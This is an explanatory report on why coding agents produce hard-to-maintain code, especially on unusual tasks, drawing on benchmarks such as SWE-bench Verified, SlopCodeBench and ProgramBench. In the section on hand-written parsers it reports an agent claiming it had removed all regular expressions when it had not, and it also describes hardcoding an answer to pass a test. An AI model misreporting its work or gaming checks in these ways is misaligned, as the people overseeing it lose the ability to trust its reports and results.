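# Why coding agents write hacky, hard-to-maintain code on non-standard tasks, and whether training can fix it

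## Coding agents, tests and maintainable code

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges a task done. A person describes the task in ordinary words, and the agent usually runs the code it has changed before reporting back. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* names Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI as popular examples. The best models now solve nearly every task in the benchmark that the industry long used to compare them. Their code can still be hard to read, extend or repair, especially when the task is unusual and the agent has no existing design to follow. This section describes how an agent works, what a test can check and what software engineers mean by maintainable code, which helps explain how a model can do well on the benchmark and still write such code.

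### One run of a coding agent

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It cannot open a file or start a program. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its tools, manages its context and runs the loop. The OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the steps for Codex:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may use, facts about the environment such as the current folder, and the user's request.
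2. The model answers with either a final message to the user or a tool call, for instance a request to run a command that prints a file.
3. If the answer is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
4. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call. Control then returns to the user.

To fix a bug, an agent typically starts by searching for the function that the user complained about. It then opens the file, edits a few lines, runs the program, reads the error and edits again. An agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, as Bolin points out, and each one lengthens the prompt. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle at once. When a conversation grows past a set threshold, the Codex harness compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter substitute.

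Two features of this loop affect code quality. The model decides when the work is finished, and no step in the basic loop checks whether the code is well organised. The model is also stateless, as Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, so the harness has to replay the conversation so far at every call. An agent that returns a week later to make another change therefore has only the files and any notes the harness has kept, and it can't recover the reasons for a design unless they were recorded there.

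A harness can be a simple loop of a few dozen lines of code, according to Willison, though most coding agents give the model a dozen tools or more. The choice of harness can change results considerably, so a benchmark score reflects both the model and the harness. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that GPT-4o solved 23% of that benchmark's tasks in one harness and 33.2% in another.

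### How a test grades code

An automated test is a short piece of code that runs a program on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) contains a compact example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy has a function, `kernS`, that turns a piece of text into a mathematical expression. When a user gave it the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, it crashed, because the code read a variable called `kern` before anything had given that variable a value. The change that repaired the bug also added one line of test:

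```python
assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)
```

This line fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. Programmers call such a check a fail-to-pass test, and it shows that the change did what was asked. A pass-to-pass test should pass both before and after the change, and it catches damage elsewhere. If a repair to `kernS` broke another part of SymPy, a test that used to pass would now fail. A change earns full marks only if every test of both kinds passes.

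### SWE-bench Verified

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this arrangement into a benchmark, *SWE-bench*. They started from about 90,000 pull requests (changes that programmers propose to a project's maintainers) in 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They kept accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and also touched the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each change and kept only the cases with at least one fail-to-pass test, which left 2,294 tasks. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, but it never sees the tests, so they are called hidden tests. Each task also has other tests, a median of 51, that check that old behaviour survives.

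The best model in the original experiments, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search routine picked out files, and the model wrote its change from those instead of working as an agent.

Some of the tasks were also unfair. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of them and discarded 68.3%, mostly because the issue was too vague or the tests could reject a correct solution. In August 2024, it published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, with the best harness then available, solved 33.2% of them. Over the next year and a half, the Verified score became a standard figure in announcements of new models.

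Scores on the benchmark have since come close to the maximum. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from the model-testing company Vals AI, ranked Claude Opus 5 first on 1 September 2026 with 97.00% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 second with 96.40%. Both ran in a minimal harness whose only tool was a command line, so strong models no longer need elaborate support on tasks like these. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

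OpenAI had stopped using the score earlier, on 23 February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, the company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. The second reason was contamination. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the issue for certain tasks, which means they had seen some of the material in training.

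These two findings make the 97% look odd. OpenAI counted about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, as extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. A score of 97% means 15 failures, so the top model must have passed at least 67 of the 82. The reviewers may have been too severe, but memory probably explains part of the score, because OpenAI also found GPT-5.2 recalling a detail from a project's release notes that the hidden tests required and the issue did not state.

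Even if every task were flawless, the score would not measure code quality, because a task counts as solved or unsolved regardless of how the change is written. For the `kernS` bug, a programmer could pass the new line of test by finding out why `kern` had no value and repairing the logic. They could also pass it by adding a line that recognises the exact text `(2*x)/(x-1)` and returns the expected answer.

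### Maintainability and technical debt

Software engineers treat correct results and ease of change as separate qualities. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC do so formally in their standard 25010, where ISO/IEC (2023) divide the quality of a product into nine characteristics. Functional correctness, the ability to give accurate results, belongs to the first of them, and maintainability is another of the nine. In the draft of a companion standard on measurement, ISO/IEC (2026) describe maintainability as the capability of a product to be modified effectively and efficiently by the people meant to maintain it. They split it into five parts:

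- modularity: a change to one component leaves the others alone;
- reusability: parts of the product can serve in another system;
- analysability: a maintainer can work out what a change would affect, or where a fault comes from;
- modifiability: a maintainer can make the change without adding defects or lowering the quality of what is there;
- testability: a maintainer can design and run a test that settles whether the product meets a requirement.

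In everyday terms, maintainability is how easily people can understand, change and extend code without breaking it. It depends partly on who makes the changes. In one of several definitions collected by arc42, a software architecture project, Kazman and colleagues measure maintainability by how much work a change takes, which they say may vary with the maintainer's skill. An agent might be able to maintain code that a person can't, or the other way round.

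Technical debt is the extra future work caused by a shortcut taken now. For example, a developer might save a few minutes by typing a tax rate into six files instead of storing it in one place. When the rate changes, somebody has to find all six copies, and if they miss one, the program starts to produce wrong invoices. According to the software company Sonar, technical debt usually makes future development more and more expensive. Like a loan, a shortcut can still be sensible. If a script is only needed for one afternoon and nobody ever changes it, the shortcut creates no extra work.

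Research on AI-written code has often looked at one quality at a time. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving such code beyond correctness, and found only 70 that measured any quality other than the one the technique targeted. Part of the difficulty is that maintainability has no equivalent of a passing test, so researchers have to rely on human or model judges, static analysers (tools that inspect code for faults and poor style without running it), or counts of some property of the code.

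### Cyclomatic complexity

One of the most common counts is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. This function works out a delivery charge:

```python
def shipping_cost(order):
    if order.country != "US":
        return 25
    cost = 5
    for item in order.items:
        if item.fragile:
            cost += 3
    if order.express:
        cost *= 2
    return cost
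```

The quick way to get the number is to count the places where the program can go one way or another, and add one. There are four here: the check on the country, the loop, the check for fragile items and the check for express delivery. The cyclomatic complexity is therefore 5, and these are five independent paths:

1. The order goes abroad, and the function returns 25 at once.
2. The order is domestic, has no items and is not express.
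3. It has one sturdy item and is not express.
4. It has one fragile item and is not express.
5. It has no items and is express.

Other routes exist, such as an express order with three fragile items, but they only recombine pieces of these five. The textbook formula, which the software toolmaker Qt also explains, gives the same answer. A diagram with one point for each of the nine statements and a tenth for the exit needs 13 connections to link every point to whatever can come next, and 13 − 10 + 2 = 5.

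The number matters because anyone who edits the function has to keep these paths in mind, and a thorough tester has to try each one. Suppose the shop adds rules for Alaska, gift vouchers and oversized parcels. Each rule added to `shipping_cost` as another `if` raises the count by at least one. A programmer can keep any single function from getting very complex by moving the rules into small functions of their own.

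Many tools and researchers treat a cyclomatic complexity above 10 as a warning. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses that cutoff to measure erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions above it. The paper also reports verbosity, a measure of wasteful and duplicated lines. ISO/IEC includes cyclomatic complexity among its measures of modularity but leaves the threshold to each project. That makes sense, because a long list of simple alternatives is easy to read despite its high score, and a function with only two paths can take a maintainer an afternoon to understand if its names are misleading.

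### Standard and non-standard tasks

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified require little design from an agent. The developers who reviewed them judged that an experienced engineer who knew the code could finish 39% in under 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour. According to Brand and Denain, the original fixes changed an average of 5 lines in the first group and 14 in the second. Nearly half the tasks come from the web framework Django, a mature project whose developers settled its design years ago. An agent working on it can see from the surrounding files where error handling belongs, which helper functions exist and what style to follow, and it has probably seen much of the code in training.

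A small charity might want a program that matches bank payments against pledges in three spreadsheets, each with its own date format, and prints a letter for each unpaid pledge. With no existing code to build on, the agent has to decide how to represent a payment, whether to write a separate reader for each spreadsheet, and where to put the matching rules. Tests could check that the program prints the right letters, but not whether adding a fourth spreadsheet would require one new reader or edits throughout the program.

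The charity's program is a non-standard task, meaning custom engineering with no common template, where the agent must choose the design itself. A personal blog is a standard task even though it too starts from an empty folder, because thousands of published examples show how to build it. A task in a mature project can be non-standard, since the owners may ask for a component unlike anything they already have.

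Orlanski and colleagues built their benchmark around the need to choose a design. They wrote 36 problems that fix only how a program behaves from the outside and leave its internal structure to the agent. Each problem unfolds in steps called checkpoints, and at each checkpoint the agent extends the code it left at the one before, without the earlier conversation. In one problem the agent builds a tool for searching source code:

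1. The tool finds exact text and simple text patterns in Python files.
2. It also handles JavaScript and C++.
3. It matches the structure of the code as well as its text.
4. It can select results by more detailed rules and repair what it finds.
5. It also handles Go, Rust and Java.

At the first checkpoint, the agent can spread assumptions about Python throughout the program or keep them in one replaceable component. Either version can pass that checkpoint's tests. The version with assumptions spread throughout needs rewriting at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth, while the other mostly needs a new component for each language.

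A coding agent can deliver code that works today but may be hard to modify after several changes. Developers now train the models behind these agents partly by reinforcement learning on test results, which rewards code that passes its tests when it is written. Whether other training could teach a model to write code that stays easy to change is a separate question.

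## What the hacky code looks like

Programmers usually call an agent's code hacky because of a few recurring patterns. Researchers have counted three of them across many programs: whole programs in one file, copied code, and new versions of helper functions that already exist. The evidence for hand-written parsers, needless guards and dead code is a documented case or an indirect measure. One first-hand report describes scripts that exist only inside shell commands. There seems to be no count or documented case of interface code stored in Python strings.

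### Single-file programs

Developers usually split a program into several files so that a maintainer can open the file on one subject and ignore the rest. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4, compiled programs with their documentation and asked for source code that behaves the same way. The models could choose the language, the files and the rest of the design. Among the 207 attempts that passed at least 75% of the hidden tests, the median solution had 3 code files, compared with 15 in the originals. The agents also wrote fewer and longer functions. Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a quarter as many functions as the original developers, and its functions were 46% longer than theirs on average.

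The gap is partly due to the agents' programs being smaller, with a median of 1,173 lines compared with 3,068 for the original developers' programs. Size doesn't explain all of it, since dividing the medians gives roughly 390 lines per file for the agents and 205 for the developers.

The charity that wanted letters for unpaid pledges could receive either of these:

```text
Constructed example

One file:       pledges.py    reads spreadsheets, matches payments, writes letters

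Several files:  readers.py    one reader for each spreadsheet
                matching.py   the rules for matching payments to pledges
                letters.py    the wording and layout of the letters
```

Both versions print the same letters, but the one with several files is easier to reuse. If the treasurer later wants a monthly summary that needs only the matching rules, the summary program can import `matching.py`. In the single-file version, somebody would first have to separate the rules from the letter-writing code, or copy them.

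The habit has not disappeared in newer models. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol for many hours on three hard ProgramBench tasks. On one, a tool for viewing differences between files, an agent working alone put nearly all its code in one file. Elsewhere, single agents divided the code into modules themselves, as newer models increasingly do. Agents that shared the work with subagents wrote more files and shorter functions, but for these long runs they were instructed to give each subagent a separate module.

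### Copied branches

A program often handles several cases that differ in one detail, and a careful programmer writes the shared part once. Orlanski shows agents pasting it into each branch instead in *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, a post about an earlier, smaller version of SlopCodeBench. One example comes from the code-search tool, at the checkpoint that introduces structural patterns. GPT-5.2-Codex produced a function of over 140 lines that builds the same kind of result in four places. Shortened, it looks like this:

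```python
for rule in rules:
    if rule["kind"] == "exact":
        # ...find the text, then build a result
        matches.append({"rule_id": ..., "start": ..., "end": ..., "match": ...})
    elif rule["kind"] == "regex":
        # ...run the text pattern, then build the result again
        matches.append({"rule_id": ..., "start": ..., "end": ..., "match": ...})
# a second loop, for structural patterns, contains two more copies
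```

The normal alternative is a small helper that every branch calls:

```python
# constructed alternative
def make_match(rule, start, end, text):
    return {"rule_id": rule["id"], "start": start, "end": end, "match": text}
```

Suppose users later want every result to include the rule's severity. A developer could add the field in one place if the code used the helper, but would otherwise have to find all four copies.

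Opus 4.5 did better at the same checkpoint. It added one branch and put the new logic in a separate class, though it then copied four fields from one result to another to add a fifth. It copied far more on a different problem, a digital circuit simulator. At the third checkpoint, it wrote a 65-line function that reads numbers in several notations. The fourth checkpoint introduced a third value, X, alongside 0 and 1, and the agent wrote a second, 75-line function with the same structure. Orlanski would have added one parameter, `allow_x`, to the first function. The agent later added more than 4,500 lines but never changed either function again. If the simulator later had to accept octal numbers, both functions would need the same edit.

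Orlanski also counted duplicated blocks across the 20 problems in that version of the benchmark. They made up about 9% of the code from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the lowest share of the four models, and nearly 25% of the code from GLM-4.7, the highest.

### Existing helpers reinvented

An agent can also duplicate a function by writing its own version from scratch. The second half of this example repeats work that the first half already does:

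```python
# constructed example
# readers.py, written last month
def parse_bank_date(text):
    day, month, year = text.split("/")
    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))

# letters.py, written today
day, month, year = payment["date"].split("/")
```

Normally, `letters.py` would call `parse_bank_date`. If the bank switches to dates such as 2027-01-31, fixing that function will make the matching work again, but the program will still crash when it writes the letters.

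Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, measured how often agents rewrite code that already exists. They built 75 tasks on open-source Python libraries, each a sequence of five requests. A good solution would call functions from the library and functions the agent had written for earlier requests. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3. They counted new code as a reinvention if it never called an existing function but called at least 80% of the functions that the existing one relies on. The share of sequences containing a reinvention rose from 13.8% after the first request to 50.8% after the fifth.

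The agents had usually looked at the functions they failed to reuse. Every combination of model and harness opened at least 98.9% of the relevant functions it had written earlier. The agents called only 67.0% to 86.4% of these functions, even though the requests listed them and encouraged reuse. Some of the misses may be defensible, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the reference solutions that determine which functions an agent should have called.

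In one real project, agents' new functions also resembled existing ones more closely than people's did. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 617 pull requests to crewAI, a framework for building AI agents, and scored each one by the closest match between a new function and an existing one. The average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. The scores come from a model that compares what functions appear to do, and a single project may not be typical.

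### Hand-written parsers

Python's standard library, a collection of ready-made modules for common jobs, includes `argparse`, which reads the options a user types after a program's name. The programmer declares each option in a line or so, and `argparse` handles different spellings, missing values and error messages.

Opus 4.7 started with `argparse` and later dropped it on forge, a SlopCodeBench problem with eight checkpoints. Forge is a command-line tool that manages records such as blueprints, units and modules. At the first checkpoint, the program's `main()` function had 38 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 13. Six lines set up `argparse`, and a short series of `if` statements sent each command to a function of its own. By the eighth checkpoint, `argparse` was gone and `main()` went through the user's words one at a time. Orlanski and colleagues print an excerpt. In simplified form,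 the code for one option looks like this:

```python
while i < len(argv):
    word = argv[i]
    if word == "--role":                 # the user typed: --role admin
        if i + 1 >= len(argv):
            emit_error(...)              # no value follows
        role = argv[i + 1]
        i += 2
    elif word.startswith("--role="):     # the user typed: --role=admin
        role = word[len("--role="):]
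        i += 1
    # ...and the same pair of branches for each of six more options
```

The pairs differ only in the option's name, yet the agent never moved the shared steps into a helper. About 30 lines of setup follow the loop, and then nested branches pick one of seven kinds of record and a command for it. The complexity of `main()` rose at every checkpoint and reached 92 by the last one, when the function was 240 lines long.

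Since `argparse` accepts both spellings without extra code, the usual way to read these options takes seven lines:

```python
parser.add_argument("--role")
parser.add_argument("--scope")
# ...one line for each of the other five
```

The agent may have had a reason to drop the module. Its first version told `argparse` to put everything after the command name into one leftover list, so an option typed there would have gone unrecognised. Forge also has strict rules for its output, and `argparse` prints errors in its own format unless the programmer overrides it. Both problems have solutions within `argparse`. Even without it, one piece of code could have served all seven options:

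```python
# constructed alternative
while i < len(argv):
    name, equals, value = argv[i].partition("=")
    if name in OPTIONS:
        if not equals:                   # the value is the next word
            i += 1
            if i >= len(argv):
                emit_error(...)
            value = argv[i]
        settings[name] = value
    else:
        other_words.append(argv[i])
    i += 1
```

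This version has four decision points, however many options it handles. The forge version has 22: the loop itself, plus two branches and a check for a missing value for each of the seven options. If the owners want the tool to reject an option that appears twice, the constructed loop needs one new check and the forge loop needs fourteen, one in each option's two branches. If a developer misses one, that option can still appear twice in one of its spellings, and a test that tries only the other spelling will pass.

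Instead of the long series of branches after the loop, a programmer would normally use a lookup table that pairs each command with its function. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) give agents similar advice during a task, suggesting that they replace repeated branches with shared logic, lookup tables or dispatch functions.

*Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a post on New York University's computer science site, describes a case related to Forge. The researcher's project had to analyse code in a special-purpose programming language, and the researcher mainly used Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. To tell variables, theorems and definitions apart, the agent used regular expressions, which match patterns in text without identifying what a word refers to. When these fell short, it added guesses, such as treating any word with fewer than three characters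 as a variable. That rule would misclassify a theorem with a two-letter name. When the researcher asked the agent to remove all the regular expressions, it left some in place but reported that it had removed them all. The researcher had already decided that it was too late to learn an existing language tool, so the fault lay in the guesswork, not in the decision to write a parser.

Writing a parser by hand can be the better design. Bendersky maintains pycparser, a parser for the C language with about 20 million downloads a day. In *rewriting pycparser with the help of an llm*, he describes using Codex to replace the parsing library it depended on with a hand-written parser. The parser in *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents* has no dependencies and passes every test in html5lib, a large public test suite for reading web pages. In both projects the parser is the product, so its owners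 have good reason to maintain it, whereas Forge only needed to read seven options.

### Needless guards and try-catch blocks

A guard is a check that skips or stops a step when something looks wrong. Orlanski and colleagues give an example from the code-search problem, simplified here:

```python
found = search(text, rules)
if not found:
    continue
results.extend(found)
```

The two middle lines have no effect, because adding an empty list to `results` leaves it unchanged. A maintainer loses a few seconds working out whether they matter.

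Guards that hide errors do more damage. A try-catch block, which Python writes as `try` and `except`, tells the program what to do when a step fails:

```python
# constructed example
try:
    amount = float(row["amount"])
except Exception:
    amount = 0
```

This works until the bank renames the column to "value". Every payment then counts as zero, and the charity sends reminders to people who have already paid. Normally, a programmer would leave out the block so that the program stops with an error that names the missing column. If some rows contain blank amounts, the programmer can catch only the error that a blank amount causes and report the row.

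It is hard to tell how common such guards are. SlopCodeBench's verbosity score combines duplicated lines with the results of 137 rules for wasteful code, so it gives no separate figure for them. In one of their prompts, Orlanski and colleagues do tell agents to avoid unusual defensive checks and try-catch blocks, among other habits.

### Dead code left behind

Dead code is code that the program no longer uses. An agent that replaces a function may leave the old one in place:

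```python
# constructed example
def match_payment(payment, pledges):       # nothing calls this any more
    ...

def match_payment_v2(payment, pledges):    # the program uses this one
    ...
```

A programmer would normally delete the first function, since version control keeps every earlier state of the code. If it is left in and the charity later wants one payment to cover two pledges, a maintainer might search for "match_payment", edit the first result and then spend an hour finding out why the letters haven't changed.

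The nearest thing to a count is an indirect measure from 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects. Huang and colleagues found that, on average, agents and people added almost the same number of lines, but people removed 25.5 lines and agents removed 16.6. The paper does not mark that difference as statistically significant. The figures also don't show whether the agents left dead code behind or had less to remove.

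### Scripts pasted into shell commands

Agents do much of their work by typing commands into a shell, and a shell command can contain a whole program:

```bash
# constructed example
python - <<'EOF'
import csv
rows = csv.DictReader(open("bank.csv"))
print(sum(float(row["amount"]) for row in rows))
EOF
```

The agent runs the script once without saving it to a file. If the treasurer asks next year how the agent reached the total, or wants the same figure without refunds, there is no script to open or edit. The usual alternative is to save the script under a clear name, or as a test if it was meant to check the program.

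In the New York University post, the agent tested its work with command-line scripts but didn't save them unless the researcher asked, so nobody could rerun them after later changes to check for the same faults. It also produced tables of results without keeping the code behind them, which made the tables hard to check.

A similar problem arises when an agent pastes Python into a permanent shell script or configuration file. Tools that check Python files will usually skip it there, and other parts of the program can't import it. But the syntax itself is harmless. An agent with only a command line may use it to create an ordinary file, and Yang and colleagues classify such commands as writing files.

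### Interface code in Python strings

A web page normally has separate files for its structure (HTML), its appearance (CSS) and its behaviour (JavaScript). A program can instead assemble all three inside Python strings:

```python
# constructed example
html += "<tr><td>" + donor.name + "</td><td>"
html += "<button onclick=\"remind('" + donor.email + "')\">Remind</button>"
html += "</td></tr>"
```

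The page works for most donors. It fails for someone whose address is o'brien@example.org, because the apostrophe ends the JavaScript text early and the button stops working. In the usual arrangement, the row sits in a template file:

```html
<!-- constructed alternative -->
<tr>
  <td>{{ donor.name }}</td>
  <td><button data-email="{{ donor.email }}">Remind</button></td>
</tr>
```

With automatic escaping turned on, the template system makes apostrophes and other special characters safe, and a separate JavaScript file reads the address from the button. A designer can then change the layout without touching Python, and a code editor can highlight a missing tag, which it probably wouldn't detect inside a string.

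### When a shortcut is reasonable

Most of these patterns make sense in some situations. A ten-line script pasted into the shell is a good way to see what a spreadsheet contains, and splitting a 100-line utility into four files has little benefit. A guard makes sense where data comes from outside the program and the programmer knows what to do with a bad row.

Heavy duplication can suit a project. The human-written library transformers, from the AI company Hugging Face, has a verbosity score of 0.451, slightly above the average of 0.44 for agents in SlopCodeBench. Orlanski and colleagues attribute the score to the library keeping a separate implementation for each family of models. Developers have to do extra work when every copy needs the same fix, but they can change one family without breaking the others.

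Willison (2026) warns, however, that developers who no longer understand the core of a long-lived program can't reason about it with confidence, so they find new features harder to plan and eventually slow down, much as they would under technical debt. An agent often can't tell whether the program it is writing will be long-lived. The charity's request for letters could have the same wording whether the treasurer plans to run the program once or every month for ten years.

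## Why unusual tasks bring out these habits

Coding agents probably write worse code on unusual tasks for four reasons. They favour code that is common on the internet, they have no existing design to copy, they lack information about who will use and change the program, and they were trained mostly on tasks that a computer can grade. The evidence that unusual tasks lead to messier code is indirect, because the closest experiments, on unfamiliar programming languages and on libraries built from scratch, measure only whether the code passes its tests. A direct test would give the same agents pairs of tasks of similar size, one with a common template and one without, and compare how easy the resulting code is to change.

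### The pull towards common code

In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that build a simple equivalent of ChatGPT from start to finish. He wanted the code to be clean enough for people to learn from, and coding agents did little to help him write it. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from the same month, Patel asked him why.

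Karpathy's main example concerns training on eight graphics chips (GPUs) at once. The chips have to share their gradients, the numbers that determine how the model will change, so that all eight copies of the model stay the same. PyTorch, a popular library for machine learning, has a standard container that does this automatically. Karpathy had deliberately left it out and written his own routine inside the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the model:

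```python
# constructed example, much simplified

# the usual way
model = DistributedDataParallel(model)   # shares gradients automatically
optimizer.step()                         # updates the model

# nanochat's way
optimizer.step()                         # shares gradients, then updates the model
```

The agents kept trying to get Karpathy to use the container. If he had added it and kept his own routine, the chips would have shared their gradients twice. The program would probably still have worked, so a test might not have caught the mistake, but the next person to edit the code would have had to work out which mechanism mattered. The agents also added try-catch blocks he didn't want and called outdated functions. Karpathy thinks they misunderstood his code because they remembered too much of how people usually write such programs.

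Agents were more useful to Karpathy on two other parts of the project. One was a report, which was mostly boilerplate, standard code that varies little between projects. The other was a faster Rust version of the component that splits text into pieces for the model. Karpathy was new to Rust, but the internet has plenty of Rust code, and he could check the result against a working Python version and tests.

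This is one developer's experience with the models of 2025, and his view of agents soon changed. In notes on X in January 2026, Karpathy wrote that he had done about 80% of his coding by hand or with autocomplete in November, but that agents were doing about 80% of it by December. He still complained that they overcomplicated code, left dead code behind and made wrong assumptions without checking them. The notes are about his programming in general, so they don't show whether agents had improved on code as unusual as nanochat.

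### Unfamiliar programming languages

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested what agents do when common code is little help. They gave six agents short, ordinary problems, such as sorting a list of numbers, to solve in four deliberately strange languages: Brainfuck, Befunge-98, Whitespace and Shakespeare. A Brainfuck program consists of symbols that move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. This one prints the letter A:

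```text
++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.
```

In each language, an agent worked through 80 problems in a fixed order. It could run its code any number of times and had three attempts at each problem's six hidden tests. After each attempt it learned only how many tests had passed, and a problem counted as solved only if all six passed in the same attempt. In an earlier evaluation, models answering the same problems in Python or JavaScript scored close to the maximum, so the difficulty came mainly from the languages.

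The agents' average scores ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%, although the same six models were within 7 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified:

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Average over the four languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, very high reasoning effort | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
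| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

The two best agents often avoided writing the strange languages themselves. For Brainfuck and Befunge-98, they wrote Python programs that generated the code, a technique called metaprogramming. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500 bytes of output passed. A one-line generator shows why this is easier:

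```python
# constructed example
print("+" * ord("A") + ".")
```

The Python code generates a Brainfuck program of 65 plus signs and a full stop, which is longer than the handwritten version but also prints A. To print Z instead, a programmer can change one letter of the Python, whereas the handwritten version needs new arithmetic.

When the researchers banned generators, Opus 4.6 solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust gave most of the same benefit, so the agents needed a familiar language but not Python in particular.

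Weaker agents gained little from written advice to build a generator. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. When the researchers also supplied a small library of working helper functions, Sonnet solved 64, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53. Haiku 4.5 only went from 4 to 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini seem to have been held back more by not being able to build such tools than by not thinking to use them.

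These results suggest that strong agents handle unfamiliar tasks by turning them into familiar ones. This can improve a program's structure, since a program that generates Brainfuck can use named variables and reusable functions, which Brainfuck itself lacks. The agents working on nanochat may have been doing much the same thing, but its owner had good reasons to do things differently.

However, Sharma and colleagues didn't grade the quality of the generators. They also gave agents standard problems in strange languages, which is almost the reverse of a charity asking for an unusual program in Python. The companies behind the strongest models don't publish their training data, so the researchers couldn't rule out that the models had seen these languages before.

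### No design to copy

An agent in a mature project can follow the existing design, but in an empty folder it has to invent one. In ProgramBench, where models chose the design themselves, they used far fewer files than the original developers.

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) tests how well agents can build libraries from scratch. Researchers at ByteDance and several partner institutions chose 104 open-source Python libraries and wrote a detailed description of each. The agent gets the description in an otherwise empty workspace and must produce an installable library. Its score is the share of the original library's tests that pass, averaged across the libraries.

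The best agent in the original experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, scored 40.2%. It averaged 51.8% on libraries of up to 1,500 lines and 25.1% on those of 4,000 lines or more. No model passed every test for more than five of the 104 libraries in a single run. Some failures came from poor organisation. For example, agents left out files that Python needs to treat a folder as a package, or linked modules incorrectly, so code with sound logic couldn't run.

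Newer models do much better on these tasks but still do worse on them than on repairs. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists NL2Repo-Bench scores of 75.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 56.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while both models solved about 96% of SWE-bench Verified. The gap is larger than it looks, because NL2Repo-Bench gives partial credit for each test that passes, while SWE-bench Verified gives credit for a task only if all its tests pass.

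It is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from having to choose a design. A library takes hundreds or thousands of lines, whereas most SWE-bench Verified repairs take a few, so agents have far more chances to make a mistake. Models have also seen some of the SWE-bench Verified repairs in training. And NL2Repo-Bench gives agents part of the design. Its descriptions average about 18,800 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads) and include the expected folder structure and a guide to the functions and classes that the tests use. An agent could follow the description and still write long, repetitive functions without losing any marks.

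An existing design doesn't guarantee good code either. Nanochat had one, and the agents tried to replace part of it. Ma and colleagues built their reuse tasks on established libraries, and agents still often rewrote functions they could have called.

### Missing context about users and maintainers

Developers usually know things about a program that nobody has written down, such as who will use it, how long it has to last and which parts are likely to change. An agent has only what is written down. If the charity's treasurer plans to open another bank account in the spring but doesn't mention it, the agent has little reason to make new spreadsheet formats easy to add. For a standard task such as a blog, the agent can guess what the owner will want from what other blogs do, but for an unusual program it has fewer similar examples to guess from.

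The unwanted try-catch blocks in nanochat may be an example. Karpathy told Patel that the agents kept trying to turn his project into production code, meaning code robust enough for a live service, even though he had made assumptions he was happy to rely on. The same blocks might be sensible in a live service, but they get in the way in code meant for teaching.

An agent could ask about such things, but people often want it to work alone, and an agent that stops to ask can do badly on a benchmark. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, GPT-5 scored 21.7% and ended 84.5% of its tasks without declaring them finished, often because it had stopped to wait for a user who would never reply. However, the paper's example is a request for permission to continue. A question about who would maintain the library might have been more useful.

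Karpathy's account is weak evidence for this explanation. Researchers could test it by giving agents the same task with and without a paragraph about the owner's plans, then making the planned changes to both versions of the resulting code. Writing the context down may not be enough, because agents in Ma and colleagues' study often failed to reuse their own earlier functions even when the request listed them.

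### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning is easiest when a computer can check the model's answers. A test can check whether the charity's letters are right, but not whether the program will be easy to extend. Models therefore get much more practice at making code work than at choosing a structure. On a standard task, an agent can borrow a structure from the many examples in its training data, which may hide the lack of practice. On an unusual task, it has to rely on its own judgement.

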